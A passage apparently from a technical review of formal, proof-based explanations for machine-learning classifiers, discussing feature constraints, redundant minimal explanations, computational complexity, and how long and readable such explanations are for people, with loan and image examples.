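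The constraints are only as reliable as the data they come from. Yu and colleagues found about 2,000 rules per dataset, and the average rule held for about 99.1% of new inputs. At that rate, a new input would break about 18 of 2,000 rules on average, and the proof does not cover an input that breaks even one. The violations may be concentrated in a few unusual inputs, but those could be the inputs an auditor is looking for.

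Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by listing the constraints that each explanation relies on. If an explanation relies on three constraints, and each fails on 1% of inputs, the proof may fail to cover as many as 3% of inputs. The proof then has an error tolerance that must be estimated from a sample, which brings it much closer to a sampling-based guarantee.

Constraints between features can also produce many superfluous explanations. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that uses only one feature. Suppose there are 21 features, the classifier returns the value of the last one, and that feature is on exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. If all the features are on, any ten of the first 20 are enough to guarantee the answer, which gives 184,756 minimal explanations in addition to the last feature itself.

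The proposed solution is to reject an explanation if another valid one covers all the same inputs and more. In this example, only the last feature remains. Checking that no better explanation exists means showing that every broader candidate has a counterexample. This is Π2p-complete and probably much harder than checking that a set is sufficient, which only requires showing that it has no counterexample. A version that uses only a sample takes polynomial time, but its explanations can again contradict each other.

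Constraints are useful for black-box methods too. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues apply them to explainers that alter a model's input and observe its output.

### How much a reader can take in

Proof-based explanations can also be too long for people to use. FAME's explanations of digits and traffic signs still contain about 110 to 330 features. Kolárik and colleagues suggest presenting their much longer formulas as visualisations, which take seconds to produce.

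Koriche and colleagues argue from psychology that explanations should be short, because people can keep about seven separate items in short-term memory but can reason about only four or five that interact. They also cite empirical studies by Narayanan and colleagues (2018) and Lage and colleagues (2019) that favour concise explanations. But even a short PAC explanation requires the reader to interpret ε, δ and D, and a local proof requires them to understand the radius.

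In an example from Koriche and colleagues, a bank approves a loan. A guaranteed explanation might need six conditions, including the applicant's income, debts, citizenship and time in employment. Of the applicants who match on income and debts alone, 98% might also be approved. Marques-Silva calls explanations that fit both an approved and a declined loan useless in practice. That seems too strong here, because the applicant learns a great deal from the two conditions. But the objection is serious for the 2% who meet both conditions and are turned down, since they can't learn from the explanation why their result was different.

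Counting features is less informative for images, because people see several hundred pixels as one picture. VeriX's explanations of traffic signs mostly mark the contents of the sign, such as the arrow or the number, and are easy to recognise. Its explanations of handwritten digits are more scattered, because the network partly relies on the absence of white pixels in the background to rule out other digits. The explanation therefore has to include background pixels that look empty to a person.
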